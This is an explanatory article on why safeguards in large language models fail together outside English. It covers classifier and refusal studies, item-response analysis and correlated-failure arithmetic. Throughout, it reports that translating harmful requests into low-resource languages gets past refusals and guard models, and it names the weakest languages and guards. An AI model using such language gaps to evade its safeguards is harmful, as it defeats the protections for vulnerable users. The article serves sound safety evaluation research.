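# English-dominated safety data and the language gaps that AI safeguards share

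## What are stacked safeguards, and how can one language defeat several at once?

People sometimes ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for harmful things, such as help with a fraud or instructions for a weapon. Developers usually stack several safeguards against these requests, so that a request that gets past one still meets the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety by itself.

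Stacking safeguards helps only to the extent that they have different weaknesses. Most of the data that developers use to build and test safeguards is in English or translated from English, but people use the same systems in many other languages. When a request is in a language that the data covers poorly, every safeguard may be weaker at once. Reliability engineers would call the language a common cause, a single condition that raises the failure rate of several protections together.

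### One request through the stack

A person might ask a chatbot to write a letter that will trick a pensioner out of her savings. In the setup that *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes as typical, the request first goes to an input classifier. This is a guard model, a separate model that only labels text safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. If it labels the request unsafe, the system can block the request before it reaches the main model.

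If the request is labeled "safe", it goes to the main model. The developer builds this model's protection into its weights through refusal training, which is fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model doesn't produce a separate verdict at this stage, only a refusal or the letter.

The model's response then goes to an output classifier, which labels it. This classifier can be another guard model or the same one in a second role. It can catch things that the input classifier could not, because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. For the letter to reach the sender, the input classifier has to pass the request, the model has to comply, and the output classifier has to pass the result.

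Pre-release evaluation is a different kind of safeguard because it doesn't block requests. The developer sends the system a set of harmful test prompts and measures the share that it answers harmfully, called the unsafe-response rate, which papers also call the attack or jailbreak success rate. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's response is safe. The developer uses the result to decide whether to retrain the model, tighten a classifier or delay the release. An evaluation with English prompts measures safety only in English. If the judge understands another language poorly, it may count harmful answers in that language as safe.

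Researchers score guard models on recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a poor value of either lowers it. Khatri and colleagues trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations and tested it on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 364,000 English question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. Precision was 0.841 and recall 0.814, for an F1 of 82.7%. The classifier therefore missed about nineteen of every hundred harmful items. That miss rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, because a classifier with higher recall and lower precision can have the same F1.

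Precision matters because every layer also stops some innocent requests. The model pipeline in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests when both classifiers are on, though its parameters are illustrative, not measured. A developer who notices a high miss rate in some language could make the classifier stricter there, but would need data that helps it tell harm from ordinary speech in that language. Without such data, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out, greater sensitivity silences more of the people who speak the language.

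### Where the data comes from, and why it is mostly English

A model learns languages in pretraining, from a very large and fairly multilingual body of text. It learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples. Mustafa and Wu (2026) report in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that developers use predominantly English datasets for this later stage. So a model can write fluently in a language in which it has seen hardly any refusals.

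A common form of training example is the preference pair, a question with two candidate answers, one marked as better. PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used collection of such pairs on safety questions, is in English. *MPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual safety training, compared models across six languages by sampling 100 items from PKU-SafeRLHF and running them through Google Translate. Training data made for several languages from the start is scarce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds only a few papers that focus on multilingual safety training sets and run training experiments with them.

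Guard models need prompts and responses labeled for safety, and these are usually in English. BeaverTails, for example, covers 14 categories of harm, but all of its text is English. Newer guard models are advertised as covering many more languages. Sabadin and colleagues mention PolyGuard, with 17, and Qwen3Guard, with 119, and add that the multilingual data for such models relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data. The number of languages advertised is therefore a poor guide to how much text people wrote or judged in each one.

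For evaluation, the best count comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One of those 16 covers 106 languages, with test cases translated automatically from English. The remaining 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Most of the datasets (112) were made for evaluation, and only six contain examples of good conversations for training. The review could not include companies' private data, so the balance inside a large developer may differ from that of the open data everyone else has to work with.

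English also stays dominant because new datasets reuse older ones. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in that review, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, and any built from an English dataset starts out in English. The research literature favours English too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing language gap. Mustafa and Wu observe that a benchmark for a poorly covered language frequently takes several institutions and outside funding, while translating an English one takes much less. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed centred on low-resource languages.

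A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, though it has roughly 230 million native speakers. The category also leaves out much everyday language use. Many people code-switch, using two or more languages within one message or conversation, and many transliterate, writing a language in a script other than its usual one. Sabadin and colleagues note that the resources for each language don't cover such use well, and that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

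### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

The case for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. Three layers that miss a harmful request with probabilities *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ will then all miss it with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃. In the illustrative pipeline of Darapaneni and colleagues, the model lets through 40% of one class of attack, the input classifier 30% and the output classifier 50%, so 6% gets past all three. The product shrinks very fast as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times.

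This reasoning assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. Darapaneni and colleagues list ways this assumption can be wrong, one of which is that layers with a weakness in the same language fail together. They argue this without measuring it, but an example shows how much it could matter.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three layers each miss 5% of harmful requests in English and 50% in another language, L. One harmful request in ten is in L. Within each language the layers fail independently, so language is the only link between their failures.

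| Invented example | English | Language L | All harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Miss rate of each layer | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Share that passes all three layers | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 1.26% |
| Estimate from the average miss rate | – | – | 0.086% |

The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. A developer who knows only that average will cube it and expect 0.086% of harmful requests to get through. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.0125% + 0.1 × 12.5%, or about 1.26%, roughly 15 times higher.

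Of 100,000 harmful requests, 90,000 are in English and 10,000 are in L. The first layer lets through 4,500 in English and 5,000 in L, so L already makes up more than half of what the second layer receives. The second layer lets through 225 in English and 2,500 in L, which leaves about 92% of the surviving requests in L. The third layer would miss 9.5% of the original mix of requests, but it misses 46% of those that reach it. The miss rate rises with each layer because the earlier layers have already removed most of the English requests, which the later layers are good at catching. About 1,261 requests get through all three layers, and all but 11 or so are in L.

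The same problem arises outside AI. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, that separately developed versions fail independently, on average over the versions that teams might write, only if the chance of failure is the same for practically every input. Their illustration uses two coins tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each therefore lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of throws. The real figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%, because the coins share a condition, even though neither affects the other.

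The gap has an exact size. Write *m*(*x*) for the chance that a layer misses request *x*. For two layers with the same *m*(*x*), failing independently on any given request,

P(both miss) = (average of *m*)² + (variance of *m* across requests).

In the invented example, the first term is 0.90% and the second, the variance, is 1.82%. Together they give the 2.7% of requests that got past both layers. A low average miss rate does not reduce the variance, which depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across languages. A layer that works well in English and badly in other languages has very uneven misses.

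Eckhardt and Lee considered interchangeable programs written to one specification, but a guard model and a refusal-trained LLM are less alike than that. When two layers have different miss rates, the covariance of those rates replaces the variance. It can be small, or even negative if one layer is strong exactly where the other is weak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe negative dependence as even better than independence. Layers that share a language of origin therefore may not share a blind spot. For instance, if a model answers a request in L with English text, the output classifier is working in the language that dominates its training data.

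Fixing one layer's weakness in L may also help more than adding another layer with the same weakness. In the invented example, adding a fourth such layer would halve the share of harmful requests that passes every layer, from 1.26% to 0.63%. Keeping three layers and making one of them as good in L as it is in English would cut the share to 0.14%.

The example so far has kept the mix of languages fixed at nine to one, but developers don't control that mix. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment and may not hold in another. Here, the environment depends on the sender's language. One in eight harmful requests gets through for a sender who always uses L, compared with one in 8,000 for a sender who always uses English. The higher rate applies both to attackers who have found the gap and to anyone who speaks only L, including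 a person in distress who asks for something dangerous and would have been better served by a refusal.

The failure rate the developer measures depends on the evaluation. If the test prompts are in English, the invented system appears very safe, with an overall failure rate of 0.0125%. If the prompts match the real mix of languages but each layer is tested separately, every layer has a recall of 90.5%, and multiplying the layers' miss rates gives an overall failure rate of 0.086%. To see the actual rate of 1.26%, the developer has to send each request through the whole stack, and to see the 12.5% rate in L, they also have to separate the results by language. If an LLM judge grades the answers and misses half of the harmful ones in L, the developer would measure 6.25% there instead.

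How closely real systems resemble the invented one has to be measured. Both refusals and classifiers are known to work unevenly across languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark in which prompts in low-resource languages drew harmful output about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open classifiers and found that they fell short of native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. It is harder to establish whether the layers miss the same requests, because average scores for separate layers don't show which requests each one missed.

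## Do models refuse harmful requests as reliably outside English?

In 2023, models refused harmful requests less reliably outside English. Sabadin and colleagues recount that Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and raised the share that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found that harmful responses were three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to bypass safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models and found all of them less safe outside English.

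The 79% figure counts an attack as successful if a harmful request works in any one of several low-resource languages. With one language at a time, GPT-4 gave harmful answers nearly half the time, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Models have changed a good deal since then, and newer measurements differ on how large the gap is and, for some models, on whether refusals are more reliable in English or in other languages.

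### Sixteen models in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured this in much more detail in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' test set, which has 315 harmful prompts, each in English and nine other languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five families that they treat as closed, meaning that outsiders can use the models but not download them. Most models ran at four sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

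OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the responses. It counted clear refusals and answers with only general information that nobody could act on as safe, but refusals that leaked some useful detail as unsafe. Two of the paper's authors also graded 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded three of the configurations instead, their unsafe-response rates rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between families mean little.

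| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

The 61 configurations cover fewer than 61 independent models, because the four DeepSeek rows are one model at four levels of randomness. Most of the models are the small or fast versions that companies sell cheaply, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may not hold for the companies' largest models.

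### How the item response model works

A raw unsafe-response rate mixes several things together. If a model does badly in Swahili, the model may be weak in general, the prompts may be hard in any language, Swahili may make everything harder, or a few prompts may have come out badly in translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the configurations are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer:

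P(safe) = σ( *α* × [ (*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*) ] )

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. A response is therefore more likely to be safe than unsafe when the ability in the first pair of brackets exceeds the difficulty in the second.

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | configuration | how safely it responds in English |
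| *δ* | configuration and language | how far its ability rises or falls in that language |
| *β* | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| *γ* | language | the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| *τ* | prompt and language | the further difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

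In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. Suppose a configuration with an ability of 1 is given a prompt with *β* = 0 and *α* = 2.72, the average in the study. It responds safely 94% of the time in English and 87% of the time in a language with *γ* = 0.3 and no other effects. If the prompt also has a *τ* of 0.5 in that language, close to the median size of 0.46 that Zhang and colleagues found, the rate falls to 63%, so a modest difficulty specific to one prompt can matter more than the language as a whole.

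The equation alone can't separate *γ* from *τ*, because raising *γ* by 0.1 and lowering every *τ* in that language by 0.1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls *τ* towards zero unless the data support another value. They acknowledge that their way of picking anchors is a heuristic. It did well in most of their simulations, but when they made half the prompts harder outside English and none easier, it chose worse anchors than a random draw. The split between *γ* and *τ* is therefore less certain than the raw rates, which don't depend on anchors.

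With that caution, the estimates fit the older picture in part. Leaving the anchors aside, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English by more than the general effect of the language. In the other seven languages, low-resource Bengali among them, the share was between 17% and 27%. Prompts about theft, property crime and weapons tended to have larger gaps than prompts about discrimination. But language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in *τ*. The rest belonged to particular prompts. (Mistranslations in MultiJail caused some of the most extreme values.)

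Zhang and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the results and tested how well different methods could tell the safe outcomes from the unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rate for the language scored only 0.531, so knowing just the language of a request is almost no help in predicting how these models respond. The full model scored 0.940, or 0.888 without *τ*. Language predicts so little partly because opposite patterns in different model families cancel out. GPT models often do worst in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok does worst in English. Language could still matter a good deal within one product.

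Answers in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili were also less consistent, with more prompts drawing a refusal on some tries and a harmful answer on others. Testing each prompt only once will therefore give noisier results in these languages, for which developers tend to have the fewest test prompts.

### Models that are least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations in the study had their highest unsafe-response rate in English. Grok accounts for most of this. Across its 16 configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In the eight that answer without first reasoning at length, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues read 300 prompts and responses from configurations that were least safe in English. They found that the labels were correct and that the models gave detailed help in English but a short refusal in the low-resource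 language.

Grok is still not well protected in Bengali, where its 18.8% rate is higher than the overall rate of any configuration from another model family. The finding that needs explaining is how rarely these models refuse harmful requests in English.

A second test set gives some support to the finding that certain models are least safe in English, but which models those were depended a lot on the test. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, the set from *All Languages Matter*, with one pass through about 3,000 prompts. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, because interface errors had removed eight Gemini configurations. However, eight Grok configurations that had been least safe in English on the first test no longer were, and eight GPT configurations had joined the group.

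Zhang and colleagues do not explain what inside the models causes this. One possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts work best in English because people wrote them in English. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because XSafety's makers used a different translation method. But XSafety's prompts are still translations, so prompts that native speakers wrote in each language would provide a stronger check.

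The mixed pattern also appears in open models, which anyone can download. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English prompts with their translations on two test sets. Olmo and both versions of Apertus failed more often after translation in nearly every language, and Olmo's failure rate rose from 0% to 13.7% on one set. On 500 prompts from the other, translation made four of the models fail between 2.4 and 4.4 times as often. Gemma got worse on only one of the two sets, and Llama was most vulnerable in English. Two recent studies of different models have therefore found that most models lose some safety outside English and a minority do not.

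### Seventy-nine languages and a much larger gap

The gap looks far bigger in *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had handled safely in English, Migone measured how often the same model answered harmfully in translation. The average rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the models. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were mostly the same for all ten models.

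Migone is a vice president at a company that sells multilingual data to AI developers (Welo Data, 2026), so the company has a commercial interest in the gap. According to the same press material, unsafe responses about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the study, describes machine-translated prompts and more than 210,000 responses scored by an automated grader.

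The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between Migone's gaps of 22% to 44% and Zhang and colleagues' finding that a third of configurations are least safe in English. Only three of Zhang and colleagues' ten languages are low-resource, and all three have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online. Migone's 78 must include many with far less. If refusals weaken mainly in the languages in which models are least capable, a test in ten larger languages will miss most of the problem.

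The two studies also used different models and prompts, which can have a large effect. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) sent 75 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and counted no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across five other languages. A Nigerian study described below gave the same model different prompts and found that 34% of its English responses were unsafe. Of these last two studies, one used a small guard model to label the responses and the other used native speakers, so the grading probably explains some of the difference too.

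Migone leaves out requests that already fail in English. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of translation, but it sets the English failure rate to zero by definition, so a model can't come out as least safe in English even if it is. At the Grok averages above, a model given 1,000 requests would answer 220 harmfully in English and 123 in Bengali. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, about 96 of the 780 requests that were safe in English will fail in Bengali. The model would then have a Bengali "bypass rate" of 12.3% on this measure, even though it fails nearly twice as often in English.

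Chance adds to the count because models often respond differently when asked the same thing twice. Some requests that a model refused once in English would have succeeded on a second try in English, and rerunning the English prompts would show how many. The method of conditioning also affects comparisons between products. Migone applied three schemes that should estimate the same quantity to the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

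Differences in counting can't account for the whole difference in results. If a configuration answers 5 of 100 requests harmfully in each language, then at most 5 of the 95 it answers safely in English can fail in the other language, a rate of 5.3%. Most of Zhang and colleagues' configurations are near that level. A rate of 22% or more must also reflect some other change, such as in the languages, models, prompts or grading.

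Garbled translation is another possible explanation, and it can push the result in either direction. A harmful request may become nonsense, which leaves the model nothing harmful to answer. It may also become an innocent question, and a grader who knows the original request then marks the model's answer as unsafe. In MultiJail's Bengali version, a prompt about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and only 43% of the configurations' responses to it counted as safe. Across the whole test set, translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in *τ*, so errors like this produced outliers more than the general pattern. This is some reassurance about nine fairly large languages, but much less about machine translation into 78 small ones.

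Migone reports that the ranking of language families can't be separated from how badly the translations degenerated. Models also differed in how they responded to each language, and those differences remained under every control. I would trust this second result more than any list of the weakest languages, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the effect of a language depends on the model.

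### When a model does not understand the request

A model that can't understand a request in some language can't give much help with it. It may apologise, repeat the question or write about something else. An evaluation that counts only harmful answers will record all of these as safe. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages, and that its answers were also less relevant.

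A model's poor understanding of a language can hide weaker refusals in that language. Suppose a model understands every harmful request in English and answers 10% of them harmfully. In another language, it understands only 40% of the requests but answers 25% of those harmfully. The unsafe-response rate is 10% in both languages, so the evaluation shows no gap. If the developer then improves the model's understanding of the second language without improving its refusals, the rate there will rise towards 25%.

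Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured understanding separately. They collected 400 openly harmful prompts in English, more than half of them newly written about Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and everyday life. A native linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language then judged whether each response in a sample of 2,160 was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The six models are now fairly old. Averaged over all six, the results were:

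| Average of six models | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 36% | 30% | 10% |
| Unsafe response | 26% | 31% | 19% |
| Understood | 79% | 68% | 40% |

Of the three languages, the models gave the fewest unsafe responses in Yoruba, but they also refused least often in it, because they understood less than half of what people asked. Three of the models never refused a Yoruba prompt. Qwen3 32B answered only 1% of Yoruba prompts harmfully, but it understood only 8% of them, compared with 99% in English.

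Pidgin is a fairer test of refusal, since the models mostly understood it. Four of the six models were less safe in Pidgin than in English, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Each model's figure for a language is based on about 120 responses, so a 5-point gap could be chance, but a 15-point gap probably isn't. The models refused 40% of political manipulation prompts in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. In Pidgin, prompts about ethnic and cultural stereotypes drew harmful answers 44% of the time, more than any other category.

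The two models that could follow Yoruba differed in how often they refused harmful requests. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the prompts, refused 55%, and had an unsafe-response rate of 6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini understood 72%, refused 1%, and had an unsafe-response rate of 41%, up from 18% in English. A model that understands a language doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests in it, but Gemini's result shows that a model can do both.

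The measure of understanding also has problems. The annotators credited GPT-4o mini with understanding only 50% of the English prompts, which seems implausibly low for that model. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have scored its short refusals as showing no understanding, though they evidently didn't do so for Gemini's refusals. In Yoruba, they marked 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as harmful but only 8% as showing understanding, so some responses were harmful without showing understanding. The model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, which is harmful if the prompt contains an ethnic insult.

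Could incomprehension explain why Grok looks safer outside English? Zhang and colleagues checked. They had GPT-4.1 mini go through Grok's responses in English and the three low-resource languages and flag those in which the model had failed to understand the language. It flagged 4.0% in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. It also flagged 0.6% in English, which gives an idea of its own error rate. Zhang and colleagues then removed the flagged responses from the total:

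corrected rate = unsafe ÷ (total − invalid − blocked − not understood)

The Javanese rate rose from 15.4% to 16.1%, and English stayed at least six points above every low-resource language. A simple failure to read the language therefore does not explain the gap.

The check counted every refusal as genuine, so it could have missed a less obvious failure. A model that half understands a message, recognises one alarming word and refuses would pass as safe, but it might also refuse a harmless question containing that word. Harmless prompts in each language would expose this, and some evidence suggests the problem is real. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used harmless prompts to test eight models that look things up with outside tools, and found that they became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones across languages. It also audited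 the apparently safe responses of four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model had avoided the required language or failed to produce a proper answer in it.

Failure to understand prompts distorts results badly for small models and for languages such as Yoruba, but much less for commercial models in larger languages. Some researchers already separate such failures from refusals. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the answers of four models in 74 languages into safe, harmful and invalid, so that useless answers did not count as refusals.

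### Filters and developers' own tests

These studies set out to measure the model's own refusals, but a company's interface may also use classifiers, and an outside researcher can't always tell whether the model or a classifier stopped a request. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, Grok's interface visibly blocked between 114 and 410 of the 50,400 requests in each language. That is less than 1%, so visible blocking explains very little of the difference between English and Bengali. Anyanwu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and the multilingual model Aya 101 on their own hardware, so their results for those two models come closer to measuring refusal training alone than their results from commercial services.

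Developers can switch off their classifiers and test each layer separately, so their results could be more informative than any of these. Few had published such results by 2025. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models that came with a system report, which describes the developer's testing of the model. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described both safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

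Governments have done some of this testing. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, partners including Japan, France, Kenya and the UK translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tried them on two open models. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that protection against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals) was the weakest of the five areas tested, and weaker still outside English.

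## Do input and output classifiers miss more harm outside English?

Most classifiers miss more harm outside English. The additional harm they miss ranges from almost none to most of what the same classifier would catch in English. This gap is hard to measure because researchers usually report F1, which mixes missed harm with false alarms, and because a guard model that does badly in another language may do just as badly in English.

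### Guards that do well in English

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared eight guards from other developers on four test sets, each in English and in a multilingual version. The eight were baselines for their own guard, which they had trained mostly on translated data. Two of the sets, MultiJail and XSafety, contain the prompts from the refusal studies above. The third, RTP-LX, contains toxic language. The fourth is OpenAI's moderation test set, which exists in other languages only as Google Translate output. The guards judged each text without any chatbot's answer, so the results describe input classifiers. Each cell gives F1 in English, then on the multilingual version.

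| Guard | MultiJail | XSafety | RTP-LX | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91 → 38 | 69 → 17 | 85 → 39 | 80 → 61 |
| DuoGuard | 89 → 42 | 61 → 26 | 92 → 50 | 71 → 49 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 91 → 80 | 67 → 35 | 84 → 83 | 71 → 59 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78 → 62 | 54 → 22 | 39 → 35 | 76 → 73 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 → 78 | 61 → 26 | 49 → 45 | 79 → 74 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 83 → 67 | 58 → 22 | 88 → 74 | 74 → 68 |
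| Google's moderation service | 83 → 81 | 50 → 42 | 90 → 83 | 60 → 54 |
| Perspective API | 54 → 45 | 28 → 7 | 97 → 82 | 69 → 64 |

All 32 scores are lower outside English. On MultiJail, a developer who chose the guard with the best English score would have picked MD Judge, which had the worst multilingual score of the eight guards. Llama Guard 3 ranked sixth in English but third in the multilingual version, where its score was less than two points lower.

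The F1 scores understate how much more harm MD Judge let through. Kumar and colleagues describe only a few of these prompts as harmless, so nearly everything that a guard flags in MultiJail really is harmful, and precision must be close to one. F1 then depends almost entirely on recall:

F1 ≈ 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall), so recall ≈ F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

By this estimate, MD Judge missed about 16% of the harmful prompts in English and 76% in the multilingual version. Llama Guard 3 was mediocre but consistent across languages, missing about a third of them in English and slightly more than a third elsewhere.

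The XSafety results are harder to interpret. Six of the eight guards lost more than half of their F1, including Llama Guard 3, whose score hardly changed on MultiJail. The guard that Kumar and colleagues trained for 17 languages also lost about half. Since such different guards all did so much worse, the test may be part of the problem. Some XSafety prompts are harmless, and Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which ones. Any mistakes it made in other languages would lower every guard's score in those languages.

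Kumar and colleagues also measured recall directly, on existing collections of toxic text in different languages. One guard caught 94% of the toxic text in an English collection and less than 1% in a Ukrainian one. In Portuguese, six of the eight guards caught a larger share than they did in English. The collections contain different texts, so subject and tone may also affect recall, but they probably can't explain a recall below 1%.

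### How high precision hides missed harm

Several of those guards are now old. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones alongside a guard they had built at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. They had an interest in the outcome, but they published precision and recall separately, for both requests and responses.

The broadest multilingual test Bai and colleagues use is PolyGuardPrompts, which Kumar and colleagues made by translating the test items of WildGuardMix, an English dataset, into 16 languages. Kumar and colleagues count none of these languages as low-resource. Bai and colleagues give no English scores in their multilingual tables, but they also tested the same guards on WildGuardMix itself, which allows a rough comparison. In the table below, the F1 columns give the English score first and the score across all 17 languages second. The precision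 and recall columns are for all 17 languages.

| Guard | Requests: precision | Requests: recall | Requests: F1 | Responses: precision | Responses: recall | Responses: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 58% | 77 → 72 | 96% | 57% | 70 → 72 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 93% | 34% | 60 → 50 | 95% | 32% | 53 → 48 |
| WildGuard | 96% | 64% | 89 → 77 | 41% | 65% | 52 → 50 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 95% | 75% | 86 → 84 | 88% | 71% | 79 → 79 |
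| Qwen3Guard, strict | 89% | 87% | 89 → 88 | 76% | 85% | 78 → 80 |
| GPT-5.1 as a guard | 88% | 72% | 84 → 79 | 62% | 79% | 67 → 69 |

Llama Guard 3 classifies 92% of responses correctly, and 96% of the responses it flags are harmful, but it misses 43% of the harmful ones. Accuracy can be this high because most of the responses are harmless. The published figures together imply that only about 18% are harmful, so a guard that never flagged anything would be about 82% accurate. ShieldGemma is 88% accurate but misses about two thirds of the harmful responses.

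Compared with English, WildGuard loses 12 points on requests and ShieldGemma loses 10, while Qwen3Guard loses only one or two. On responses, ShieldGemma is the only guard in the table that loses more than two points, and several do slightly better than in English. Responses are usually longer than requests and spell out the harm, which may make it easier to detect. If that is the reason, an output classifier could catch some of what an input classifier misses in these languages.

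The comparison is too rough to show whether classifiers miss more harm outside English. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 29 on the English responses and 74 on the multilingual ones. Translation can't plausibly improve a guard's score that much, so something other than language must have differed between the two tests. Results also vary between laboratories. Kumar and colleagues measured an F1 of 68 for Llama Guard 3 on PolyGuardPrompts requests and 66 on responses, while Bai and colleagues found 72 for both. A gap of about five points could therefore come from how a laboratory runs the guard.

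A guard can have low recall even when it detects most of the harmful text. Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Its loose setting lets controversial text through, and its strict setting flags it. On RTP-LX requests, its recall was 35% in the loose setting and 83% in the strict one, while precision fell only from 98% to 90%. Most of the toxic requests missed in the loose setting had therefore been labelled controversial. A developer can catch those by changing the setting, which wouldn't help if the guard had labelled them safe.

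Llama Guard 3's recall on the same requests was 29%, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a serious language gap. Kumar and colleagues found that its F1 on RTP-LX was 49 in English and 45 in the multilingual version, so it misses most of this toxic language in English too, probably because its makers designed it more for hazards such as crime and sexual exploitation than for rudeness. Language is a much better explanation for the results of MD Judge and DuoGuard, which lost more than 40 points on RTP-LX.

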